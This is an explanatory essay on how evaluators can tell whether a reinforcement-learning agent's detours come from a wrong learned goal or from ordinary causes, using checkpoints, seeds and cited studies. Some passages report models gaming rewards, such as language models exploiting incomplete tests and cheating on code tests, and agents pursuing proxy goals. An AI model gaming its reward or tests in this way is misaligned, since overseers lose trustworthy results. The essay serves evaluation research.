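If an agent's choices follow a single scale of preference, and it picks blue over red 73% of the time and red over grey 73% of the time, it should pick blue over grey about 88% of the time. A result near 50% would count against such a scale. The preference scores predicted most choices in the mazes correctly, so the preferences were not just noise, but an agent that is consistently more distracted by some colours than others could produce a similar pattern.

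The scores also reflected training history. Brown and Young trained most of their 108 agents on one goal and then on another, and the agents often remained attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the new goal didn't share them. An attraction to blue may therefore come from an earlier stage of training that rewarded the agent for reaching something blue, which is worth checking before concluding that the attraction is accidental.

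### What each explanation predicts

Evaluators should first run tests that leave the agent unchanged. Further training can alter or remove a wrong objective as well as an ordinary cause of inefficiency, so a detour that disappears during training is harder to interpret than one that disappears when the evaluator switches off random actions. If training is unavoidable, the evaluator needs to train a second copy of the agent under the original conditions for comparison.

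Limited ability is the broadest of the ordinary explanations and may need several tests. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes separate checks of perception, memory, planning and decision-making for agents that navigate by sight and language, and attributes each failed run to one of these four abilities. The scheme has no category for a different goal, so an agent that navigated skilfully to the wrong place would have to count as a failure of one of the four. An evaluator should therefore check whether the agent was pursuing a different target before using the scheme.

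The table assumes that the rival objective includes visiting the blue tile and that the agent values the tile enough to make the detour in the altered level.

| Explanation | What to change | What it predicts | What a different objective predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | Switch off random actions | The detour disappears at once | The detour stays |
| A route learned around random steps | Train with less noise, starting some episodes on the short route | The detour disappears | The detour stays |
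| Entropy bonus | Lower the bonus gradually and continue training | The detour becomes rarer | The detour stays or becomes more regular |
| Risk aversion | Make the short route always pay its average, and continue training | The agent switches to the short route | The detour stays |
| Missing information | Show the information from the start, and continue training | The detour disappears | The detour stays |
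| A false map | Move the tile to the other side of the route | The agent keeps to its old route | The agent follows the tile |
| Too little training | Train for longer | The detour becomes rarer | The detour may stay, though training can also remove it |
| Limited ability | Mark the shortest route, with practice if needed | The agent takes the marked route | The agent still visits the tile |
| Distraction | Put a wall beside the route, open at both ends | The agent stalls beside the tile or passes it | The agent turns off early and goes round the wall |

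## Does the odd behaviour disappear with more training?

An agent usually learns to reach its goal long before it learns the shortest route. If an evaluator finds a detour in a checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved at one point in training), more training might remove the detour. Training for longer is therefore an obvious way to test whether the detour comes from incompetence or a wrong goal, but it can also remove a wrong goal or leave incompetence in place.

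### Why small detours disappear late

Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 at the charging station, with $\gamma = 0.999$, the discount factor that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. Arriving 20 steps late multiplies the return by $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$, a loss of about 2%, whereas never arriving reduces it to zero. The four-step detour over the blue tile reduces the return by only 0.4%.

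This small difference is hard for the learning algorithm to detect because returns vary much more with the level and the agent's random actions. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 1,800 episodes with the 20-step delay and 1,800 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the same delay reduces the return by 64%, and two episodes of each kind would be enough. A critic can remove some of this noise once it has learned to predict which levels are hard.

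Information about the reward also spreads slowly. The one-step updates in Q-learning and Sarsa carry it back one square per trip, so on an untrained eight-step route the estimate for the first move can't change until the eighth successful trip. PPO usually carries it back further in each update, but with diminishing weight. At Abdel Sadek and colleagues' settings, an unexpected reward 20 steps after an action counts towards that action with a weight of 0.35, and one 100 steps later with a weight of 0.005. Learning the early moves on a long route therefore depends on the critic's estimates for the squares in between. The information spreads even more slowly through rarely visited squares, and an agent that has settled on a detour rarely visits the squares on the short route.

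Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, measured how late efficient routes can arrive. They trained a simulated robot to reach given coordinates in buildings it had never seen, without a map, and scored each episode by

$$\text{SPL} = S\,\frac{l}{\max(l, p)}$$

where $S$ is 1 if the robot stops at the target and 0 otherwise, $l$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ is the length of the robot's path. The robot reached 90% of its best performance after 100 million steps but was still improving at 1 billion. After 2.5 billion it failed in about one episode in 1,000 and came within 3% of a program that always took the shortest path. It needed this much practice even though the reward included the SPL score itself and a small penalty for every step. An earlier comparison, at 5 million steps, had found learned navigation worse than classical mapping and planning, and by 75 million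 steps the order had reversed.

A flat learning curve doesn't prove that an agent has finished learning either. PPO updates the policy from a limited sample of episodes and restricts how far each update can move it. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trained agents to move 512 simulated robot bodies. When the restriction was loose, performance levelled off too early, even though each update still changed the policy a lot. The agent was jumping around a good solution instead of settling on it. Tightening the restriction in a stalled checkpoint made learning resume at once, and the agent caught up with agents that had trained under the tight restriction. Loosening it in a good agent lowered performance to the plateau.

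An advantage of 2% is easily lost in updates this noisy. If an evaluator keeps training with the same settings and sees no improvement, they may only have extended a plateau, so the result doesn't show that the agent prefers the detour. More data per update also helps. In Kinetix, a varied collection of simulated physics tasks, performance stalled after fewer than ten billion steps with standard settings, but improved steadily up to a trillion steps when training used more than a million copies of the environment at once.

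### Comparing checkpoints

Saving checkpoints throughout training and running them all on the same fixed levels is a better test than looking at the final agent. The training curve is a poor substitute if the mix of levels changes during training, because an agent's score can fall as the levels get harder even while the agent improves. For this reason, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) used a fixed set of programming problems and candidate solutions to follow language models through training.

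The evaluation settings also have to stay the same. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that policy entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are, fell as agents' behaviour became more goal-directed. If an evaluator samples actions from each checkpoint, later routes may be straighter only because they contain fewer random moves. Running every checkpoint with greedy action selection as well would show whether the preferred route has changed.

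The intended return, the proxy return and the excess path length are best plotted separately, because a combined score can hide whether an agent is inefficient or failing. An SPL of 0.9 could come from a robot that always arrives but takes a path 11% too long, or from one that takes the shortest path in 90% of episodes and fails in the rest.

The evaluator should measure excess path length as the number of steps beyond the shortest path to the place the agent reached, because a mouse that walks straight to the wrong corner is navigating well. The evaluator should also compare checkpoints only on levels that all of them complete. Otherwise the average excess can rise just because later checkpoints have begun to solve harder levels, on which they still take long routes.

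On distinguishing levels, the plots might look like this:

| Explanation | Intended return | Proxy return | Excess path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Rises | Stays near the rate for a control target | Falls |
| Stable proxy goal | Stays low | Rises and stays high | Falls on the way to the proxy's target |
| Proxy goal that training later replaces | Stays low, then rises | Rises, then falls | Low on the way to the proxy's target, later low on the way to the intended one |
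| Later loss of ability | Rises, then falls | Falls or stays low | Grows |
| Later change to a proxy goal | Rises, then falls | Rises late | Stays low |

Deterioration late in training is common enough to plan for. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes agents whose learning deteriorated late in long runs under prioritised level replay, a method that repeats selected training levels. Limiting the growth of the network's weights and changing how the network learned its value estimates improved performance and reduced the late decline. The decline was therefore at least partly a training fault, and an agent that starts wandering late in such a run hasn't necessarily acquired a new goal.

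Beigi and colleagues' language models deteriorated differently. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests that the models could exploit. The share of programs that passed the full tests peaked and then fell to about a quarter of its peak, while success on the incomplete tests climbed. Someone who plotted only the intended score might have concluded that the model was forgetting how to program. (The reward itself was faulty here, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation.)

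A fourth plot can help to interpret a plateau. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) counts the states in which an agent's chosen action changes from one evaluation to the next:

$$D(\pi_t, \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{s} \mathbf{1}[\pi_t(s) \neq \pi_{t-1}(s)]$$

If the return is flat but this count stays high, the policy may be changing erratically, as Beukman and colleagues' stalled agents did. A low count means the policy has settled, though it may still be a bad policy.

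### A wrong goal halfway through training

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a mouse in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner. The floor was an 11 by 11 square with no inner walls, so they could calculate each checkpoint's regret exactly. In the run they describe most fully, the cheese was in a random position in 60% of training levels and in the top left corner in the rest.

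The mouse went through three long stages with abrupt changes between them. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then took a shortest path to the top-left corner, choosing one through the cheese if there was one. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The first stage looks like bad navigation, because a mouse that has reached an edge keeps wasting moves against the wall. If it starts five squares below the corner and five to the right, it takes about 12.5 steps on average to reach the corner instead of 10. The second stage looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues note that if training had stopped at checkpoint 2,000, the agent would have seemed misaligned to a designer who wanted it to seek the cheese.

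Across 12 combinations of settings, with 14 or 15 seeds each, agents with a higher discount factor $\gamma$ took longer to move from the first stage to the corner-seeking stage. By a rough calculation, the 2.5 wasted steps reduce the return by 7% at $\gamma = 0.97$ but only 2.4% at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with 60% or 70% of levels placing the cheese at random, agents went directly from moving up and left to seeking the cheese. A setting unrelated to the intended goal can therefore affect whether an agent pursues a wrong goal for part of training.

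Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with a theory of an idealised learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. The learner prefers the simpler of two policies until it has seen about $n$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

Measured complexity averaged about 126 in the corner-seeking stage and 329 in the cheese-seeking stage. If the complexities of two policies differ by 200, the idealised learner switches to the better one after about 20,000 episodes when that reduces regret by 0.1, and after about 250,000 when it reduces regret by 0.01. On this account, a small inefficiency can last a long time without any fault in the training if removing it takes a more complex policy. The theory doesn't establish that ordinary gradient training behaves like the idealised learner, but the measured complexity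 did rise sharply whenever the regret dropped.

### Overharvesting in Tree Gridworld

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that went through a similar middle period while learning without resets. In Tree Gridworld, the agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees, and earns 1 for each tree it chops. New trees appear more often when more are standing. With $n$ trees left, the probability of a new one at each step is

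$$\max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right)$$

The chance of a new tree appearing on each step is about 0.29 with nine trees and 0.09 with one. With none, a new tree takes a million steps to appear on average. The best policy is to chop freely when there are many trees and hold back when there are few.

To see what the agent had learned, Shah and colleagues took the policy from various points in training and tested it for 200 steps with a fixed number of trees, replacing each tree as soon as the agent chopped it. They scored its affinity for trees as 0 if it chopped as many as a random policy and 1 if it chopped as many as a policy that always went for trees. The run had four phases:

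- At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so there were usually 10 standing.
- As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It still went for trees when only one to three were left.
- Most copies of the environment lost all their trees, and the reward stayed near zero for a long time. The agent eventually stopped seeking out the last one to three trees, after which the trees and the reward recovered.
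- In the end it left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. Most copies then had between six and nine trees.

Runs with other random seeds produced the same pattern. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum probability of a new tree appearing to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" classifies the overharvesting as goal misgeneralisation. Until the first peak in reward, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". When it became good enough to chop down all the trees, its behaviour matched the second goal.

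Inexperience explains the same behaviour. The agent had never experienced a shortage that it had caused, so it had little chance to learn that the last tree was worth keeping. An agent whose objective was long-run reward, but which expected trees to keep appearing, would also have chopped the last one. The discount factor matters too. If walking takes no time, leaving one tree standing and harvesting each new one yields about 0.09 per step, so chopping the last tree is the better choice unless $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.91.

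Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether a little further training would have taught the agent to harvest sustainably. The long collapse suggests it needed more than a little, but the collapse also left it almost nothing to learn from. With all 256 copies of the environment bare, a new tree would have appeared in any of them only about once every 3,900 steps. A fairer test would put the overharvesting checkpoint back among 10 trees, restore them whenever they ran out, and compare its progress with that of an untrained agent. Without that test, inexperience seems the better explanation, because it accounts for the overharvesting and the recovery without a change of goal.

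### Missing time and missing situations

More training helps only if it includes the situations the agent has yet to learn about. Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld experiment illustrates this. The numbers in the agents' names (train25, train100 and train200) give the length of a training episode in steps, not the amount of training. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which point its performance had levelled off, and train25 completed about eight times as many episodes as train200.

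The agents move on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each monster attack. A shield earns no points, but it destroys the next monster that attacks. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the train25 agent had little experience of a grid without them. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and collected fewer apples than train200. The train100 agent behaved almost exactly like train200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of a random agent. Shah and colleagues ran ten seeds, discarded the best and worst, and averaged the other eight to get these results.

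More training was unlikely to stop train25 from picking up useless shields, because its performance had already levelled off after billions of steps. It needed longer episodes. If an agent's odd behaviour persists through further training on the same levels, the behaviour may never hurt its performance on those levels.

Longer training can partly compensate when the necessary situations are rare but not absent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish. They extended their usual runs from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion for ordinary training and 500 million for the regret-based methods, with three seeds each, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels every 100 million steps.

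With one distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that pursued the dish some time after 200 million steps. The fewer distinguishing levels there were, the less further training helped. Even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training was less robust than most of the regret-based methods were within 200 million.

At the researchers' settings, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million sampled levels. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the agent sees about 1,600 of them in 200 million steps and nearly 12,000 in 1.5 billion. If only one in 100,000 is distinguishing, it sees about 16 and 120. A better choice of levels could provide these examples directly, whereas training for seven and a half times as long supplies them slowly.

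The improvement was slight, and it came from the environment where ordinary training was already least prone to the problem. Even so, the dish was a proxy goal by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tests, and longer training removed it. A blue-tile detour that disappears with more training could therefore still have come from a wrong goal.

### What further training can leave in place

Training can also add a new goal without changing an old one, as it often did in Brown and Young's mazes. In their simple model of how the agents came to value objects, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the goal object's colour and shape until the object is valuable enough, then stops changing them.

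Suppose that level is 4 and that colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue tile gives blue and tile a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red and cross also rise to 2, and nothing reduces the value of blue tiles. If the second goal is instead a blue cross, it already has a value of 2 because it is blue, so training adds only 1 to each feature. Blue rises to 3 and cross only to 1, whereas training on the blue cross alone would have given each a value of 2.

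The trained agents showed this second effect too, as a feature that both goals shared grew stronger while the new feature gained less. The model simplifies a good deal, and a version that left out the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Still, it suggests checking whether the later training levels contain blue tiles. If they contain none, more training gives the agent no reason to stop visiting blue tiles. Levels with a blue tile off the direct route would give it one, because each visit would take extra steps.

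Incompetence can be just as persistent as a misaligned objective. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs agents that keep behaving badly even though they receive exact returns and fit their data as well as possible. The agent's internal features suit the data its current policy produces, and they lead it to underestimate a better policy. It would rate that policy higher if it first adapted its features to data from it, but more accurate training on the same data doesn't help. The paper proves this for specific small models and does not show how often it happens in ordinary networks, but it means a detour can survive unlimited practice without the agent valuing anything along the way.

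Further training produces a different agent from the one that took the detour. If a team plans to use the mouse from checkpoint 2,000, it matters little that the mouse from a later checkpoint would have gone to the cheese. Picking the checkpoint with the highest training reward doesn't solve the problem either. Shah and colleagues chose their CoinRun agents this way, and those trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ignored it when it was placed elsewhere. The team therefore has to run the distinguishing levels on the exact checkpoint it intends to use, and run them again if it trains that agent further.

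## Does the odd behaviour return when the agent is retrained from another seed?

A detour in one trained agent may be an accident of its training run. To check, an evaluator can train more agents in the same way from different seeds and give them all the same tests. If most of the new agents also visit the blue tile, the cause is probably something they share, such as the levels, the reward or the learning algorithm. If none do, chance events in the original run may have produced the habit, or it may be too rare to appear in a few more runs.

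### What a seed changes

A seed sets a program's random number generator. In reinforcement learning it usually determines the network's initial weights, the training levels and the agent's random actions, and so affects all the experience the agent learns from. Two runs with the same seed should give the same results, but *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that with widely used software they can still differ. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a network to predict the movements of a simulated lunar lander, so that a planner could use the predictions to land it. With the same seed, the planner averaged 158 points over the last ten checkpoints of a run on one graphics card and −32 on another.

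A detour rate can vary between episodes of one agent, between agents trained from different seeds, and between training procedures. If ten agents from different seeds all have a true detour rate of 30%, and an evaluator watches each for 100 episodes, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, so a spread from 21% to 39% is not evidence that the seed matters. If instead one agent makes the detour in 90 episodes and the other nine in two or three each, the seed clearly matters, even though the average rate is only about 11%.

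In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) separated the first two kinds of variation in Atari games. They trained agents from ten seeds with each of three algorithms in five games, then recorded 100 games per agent. In some cases all ten agents had similar, wide distributions of scores, so a few games from each would have wrongly suggested that the seeds differed. With one algorithm in Q\*bert, each agent's scores fell into two clusters, and the overall average of 2,425 was among the scores the agents were least likely to get. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents' scores.

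They also warn that choosing the best of several agents by its score favours agents whose scores vary a lot. The same bias affects a search for odd agents. The highest detour rate among 100 agents is probably partly due to luck, so the evaluator should measure that agent again on new levels.

Measuring variation between training procedures requires several seeds for each procedure. Brown and Young used only one seed for each sequence of goals, and argue that the many similar sequences serve much the same purpose as extra seeds. Their argument is reasonable for broad patterns, such as shape mattering more than colour, but similar sequences can't show whether one agent's unusual preference came from its goals or its seed. Their 96 two-stage agents also began as copies of 12 one-stage agents, so eight agents could share a quirk that arose by chance in the agent they were copied from.

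### A thousand agents in a small maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) is the most thorough study of how the training seed affects the goal an agent learns. It builds on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Several training runs had produced the same preference, which suggested that the agents had learned to seek a colour and ignore shape.

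Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the images the agent receives. The program shrinks each one from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, and in a sample of 100 levels this made line objects disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. An agent that went to the gem may therefore have been unable to see the line. Retraining from more seeds would not have exposed the problem, because every agent received the same shrunken images.

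They built a simpler maze that was always 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends. Both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. Altogether they trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In a typical experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, then tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

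They measured capability and preference separately, using average episode length for capability. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96. The average can mislead because an agent that is perfect in most levels but stuck in the rest may average 200 steps with a median of 4, though this was rare.

To measure preference, they counted how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often this happens, they made the second object invisible. Agents still stepped on it on their way to the yellow line in about 20% of episodes, so they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

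Most of the first 100 agents were capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several capable agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents now preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, even though their training differed only in the seed.

This happens largely because of how the images encode colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the line the agent trained on, but in the red channel a yellow gem is a better match than a green line. Both methods work equally well in training, so the agent learns one or the other by chance.

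The coloured background textures seem to have made one channel more useful than the other. With plain black backgrounds, roughly as many of 100 new agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

The colour channel explains much, but not all, of the difference between agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained to reach a red line on a black background to prefer the same object, because they had only one channel to use. But when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again divided about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

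Researchers looking for rarer behaviour trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each one on 11 different pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 was also unusual, but it did worse than a random agent when both lines used a single colour channel. Two others were indifferent between white and yellow lines, as though they ignored the blue channel.

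Agent-439's strong preference was measured on 1,000 levels per pair, so it can't be a fluke of the test episodes. But the researchers found it by searching through 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, and a search that wide will nearly always find an agent that is extreme in some way. One case also gives only a rough estimate of how common the preference is, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 agents to 1 in 90.

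### Runs that fail

The seed can also determine whether an agent learns at all. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained agents to move simulated bodies using camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks chosen because their results varied so much. On a task where a two-legged robot had to walk, several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of these made none in the next 500 either. The other runs ended with fairly similar scores.

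Bjorck and colleagues found little evidence that unlucky initial weights cause poor runs. They trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experiences but differed in everything else, and the scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated.

A better explanation was that the agents' actions had become stuck at their limits. The network's output $x$ passes through the function $\tanh(x)$, which keeps every action between −1 and 1. The learning signal that reaches the network is proportional to the slope of this function:

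$$\frac{d}{dx}\tanh(x) = 1 - \tanh^2(x)$$

The slope of tanh is 1 at $x = 0$ but only about 0.0002 at $x = 5$, so an agent whose outputs are very large before tanh is applied hardly learns. It also pushes its joints close to their limits most of the time. This movement results from training that stalled at the start, though an observer might take it for a deliberate style.

How much the seed matters depends on the training procedure. Keeping the outputs small and making some other changes reduced the standard deviation of the walking scores across 40 seeds from 350 to 6, and raised the average from 769 to 964. With further changes, the average spread over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of what it had been.

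Large differences between runs still occur in recent work. Five of Smolyanskiy and Shock's eight lunar-lander runs collapsed, but none did with the same eight seeds on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that a certain statistic could predict a model's performance, based on a correlation of −0.71 in a single run. In later runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

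### Language models from several seeds

A language model's average performance can be stable from seed to seed even when its individual choices vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two outliers among the largest models. But on multiple-choice questions, agreement between two models of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Small size may partly explain this. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, whereas those of smaller models never did.

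Later stages of training can also add variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned the same model three times. Two runs scored about 76 and the third 68.7, yet all three models reasoned in the intended language throughout. *Why2Speak* (2026) used three seeds for each of two rewards. Runs with the same reward differed more than the two rewards did, and one measured effect changed sign. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), however, trained code-writing models from three seeds, and their scores varied by about one percentage point or less. A developer can't assume in advance how much seeds will matter.

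The same uncertainty affects research on misaligned models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, to test whether they would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Two models did so with both seeds and three with only one. In each of those three, both runs shifted towards misalignment, but only one shift was statistically significant, so the seed may have had less influence than these counts suggest.

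### How many runs are enough

If a share $q$ of training runs produces a behaviour, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For a behaviour as rare as Agent-439's appeared to be, the probability $q$ that a single run shows it is 1/512, so ten runs have only about a 2% chance of showing it at least once. Reaching a 50% chance takes 355 runs, and reaching 95% takes about 1,530.

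When none of the $n$ runs shows the behaviour, the same formula gives an upper bound on how common it could be. The largest $q$ that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, which gives roughly $q = 3/n$ once $n$ is more than about 20. The last column of this table uses the exact formula:

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10 behaviour | 1-in-100 | 1-in-512 | Upper bound if no run shows it |
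|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 2% | 26% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 18% | 3% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% | 0.6% |

The agent that first made the detour doesn't count towards $n$, because the evaluator chose it for its detour. Extra test episodes don't count either, because they measure the same agent more precisely without adding another training run.

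One retrained agent that stays off the blue tile rules out very little, and even if ten stay off it, up to a quarter of runs might still produce an agent that visits it. A single new agent that repeats the detour is strong evidence that the original was not a rare accident, because a 1-in-512 accident would recur in one new run with a probability of only 1/512.

Comparing two training procedures can take many more runs than the common two or three. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that, given how much its results varied between seeds, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each procedure, and detecting one half as large, 3.2 points, would take about 40.

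### Interpreting the result

Suppose an evaluator trains 20 more agents for the charging-station task, and 18 of them visit blue tiles far more often than matching grey ones. Chance in the original run is no longer a plausible explanation, but the result doesn't show whether the agents have a goal involving tiles. Goal misgeneralisation can recur across seeds. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents, for example, preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Ordinary causes can also produce the same behaviour across seeds. A Sarsa agent will keep away from a cliff whatever its seed, and a large entropy bonus will make agent after agent loiter. The evaluator still has to test the ordinary causes by changing them one at a time, and can now do so with several agents.

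The 20 agents might instead all make detours, but some might visit blue tiles, others grey tiles, and a few might keep to the left-hand wall. This would suggest that the training levels do little to discourage detours, and that the detour each agent learns depends on chance, much like the colour channel the maze agents used. An evaluator who counted only visits to blue tiles would wrongly conclude that only a few runs had the problem.

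If only one agent in 20 makes the detour, the evaluator needs to know how well that agent performs otherwise. An agent that often fails to reach the station, or that bumps into walls on levels without tiles, may come from a failed run. An agent that reaches the station reliably and goes to the tile by a sensible path is more like Agent-439, and may have an unusual goal. (Whether its errors vary from attempt to attempt is a separate matter from whether it differs from other agents.)

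The other 19 agents need the same check, because an agent that can't do anything useful can't display a wrong goal. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write programs, with a penalty for cheating on the tests. After 360 steps, none of the ten runs was producing solutions that passed by cheating. But in one run 98% of the submitted programs were empty, compared with 35% or less in the others, so the lack of cheating in that run is no evidence that the penalty had taught the model to be honest.

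Varying the parts of the seed separately also helps. If the detour returns whenever the training levels are the same, even with new initial weights, those levels may happen to contain many blue tiles close to the station. If it appears in only some runs while the levels stay fixed, the weights or the random actions are the more likely cause. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's seeds changed both the weights and the levels, so we can't tell from their results which of the two made Agent-439 unusual.

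### When retraining is too expensive

Finding a 1-in-512 behaviour with 95% confidence would take about 1,000 hours of computing in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, and about 61,000 hours, or seven years on one processor, in the original environment. Shrinking the environment is therefore often the only way to study many seeds, but a small maze may lack whatever caused the behaviour in the large one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalisations about shape.

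Another option is to repeat only the last stage of training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) did this from a shared starting point, and cautions that the resulting spread does not measure the variation of the whole training process. This limitation could be serious for an evaluator interested in goals, since Brown and Young found that agents often kept preferences from an earlier stage. If an attraction to blue tiles arose in the first stage, all the retrained copies would inherit it, and the evaluator might wrongly attribute it to the last stage or the reward.

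Branching from an earlier checkpoint captures more of the variation between runs. Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs were almost unrelated even though they started from the same weights and experience, so copies of a very early checkpoint might vary nearly as much as fresh runs. But branching that early saves little computing, and copies of a late checkpoint will have much more in common.

Researchers who can't afford to train language models can use public collections such as PolyPythias, which includes about 7,000 checkpoints. These collections can show how often a trait varies with the seed in small models, but they contain no runs of the model a developer is worried about.

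*What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for quantities that many measurements within one run can determine, such as a program's speed, but not for small gains from training or for claims that a method is stable. By the same reasoning, testing one agent on a thousand varied levels can establish that it seeks out blue tiles, which is what a team needs to know before deploying it. The team would have to train more agents to claim that the training method produces agents that seek out blue tiles.

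## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent is pursuing?

Testing an agent on a thousand levels can show that it keeps going to blue tiles. To conclude that it is pursuing them, an evaluator also has to assume something about how well the agent turns its goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that no amount of observed behaviour can supply this assumption. The paper is about people, but its argument applies to any agent.

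### One policy, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork where it can go straight to the charging station or go over the blue tile, and it always goes over the tile. At least three explanations fit:

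| Planner | Reward for going straight | Reward for going over the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks the worst action | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes over the tile, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

Behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent is pursuing. The same behaviour could come from an agent that plans perfectly and gets what it wants, one that plans perversely and gets the opposite, or one that follows a fixed habit and wants nothing. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless.

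Watching more environments doesn't help. If the evaluator moves the tile and the agent follows it, a perverse planner that wants to avoid the tile still fits, and the habit becomes "go wherever the tile is". (The agents-and-devices calculation escaped this problem only by limiting the rules a device could follow.) In general, let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

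$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

so the two pairs make the same choice in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it has never met. Further observation would add nothing.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A fixed habit with no reward is hardly more complex than the policy, so it is close to the minimum. The perverse version of any explanation is only two minus signs longer. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the habit either, because the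 habit runs as quickly as the policy.

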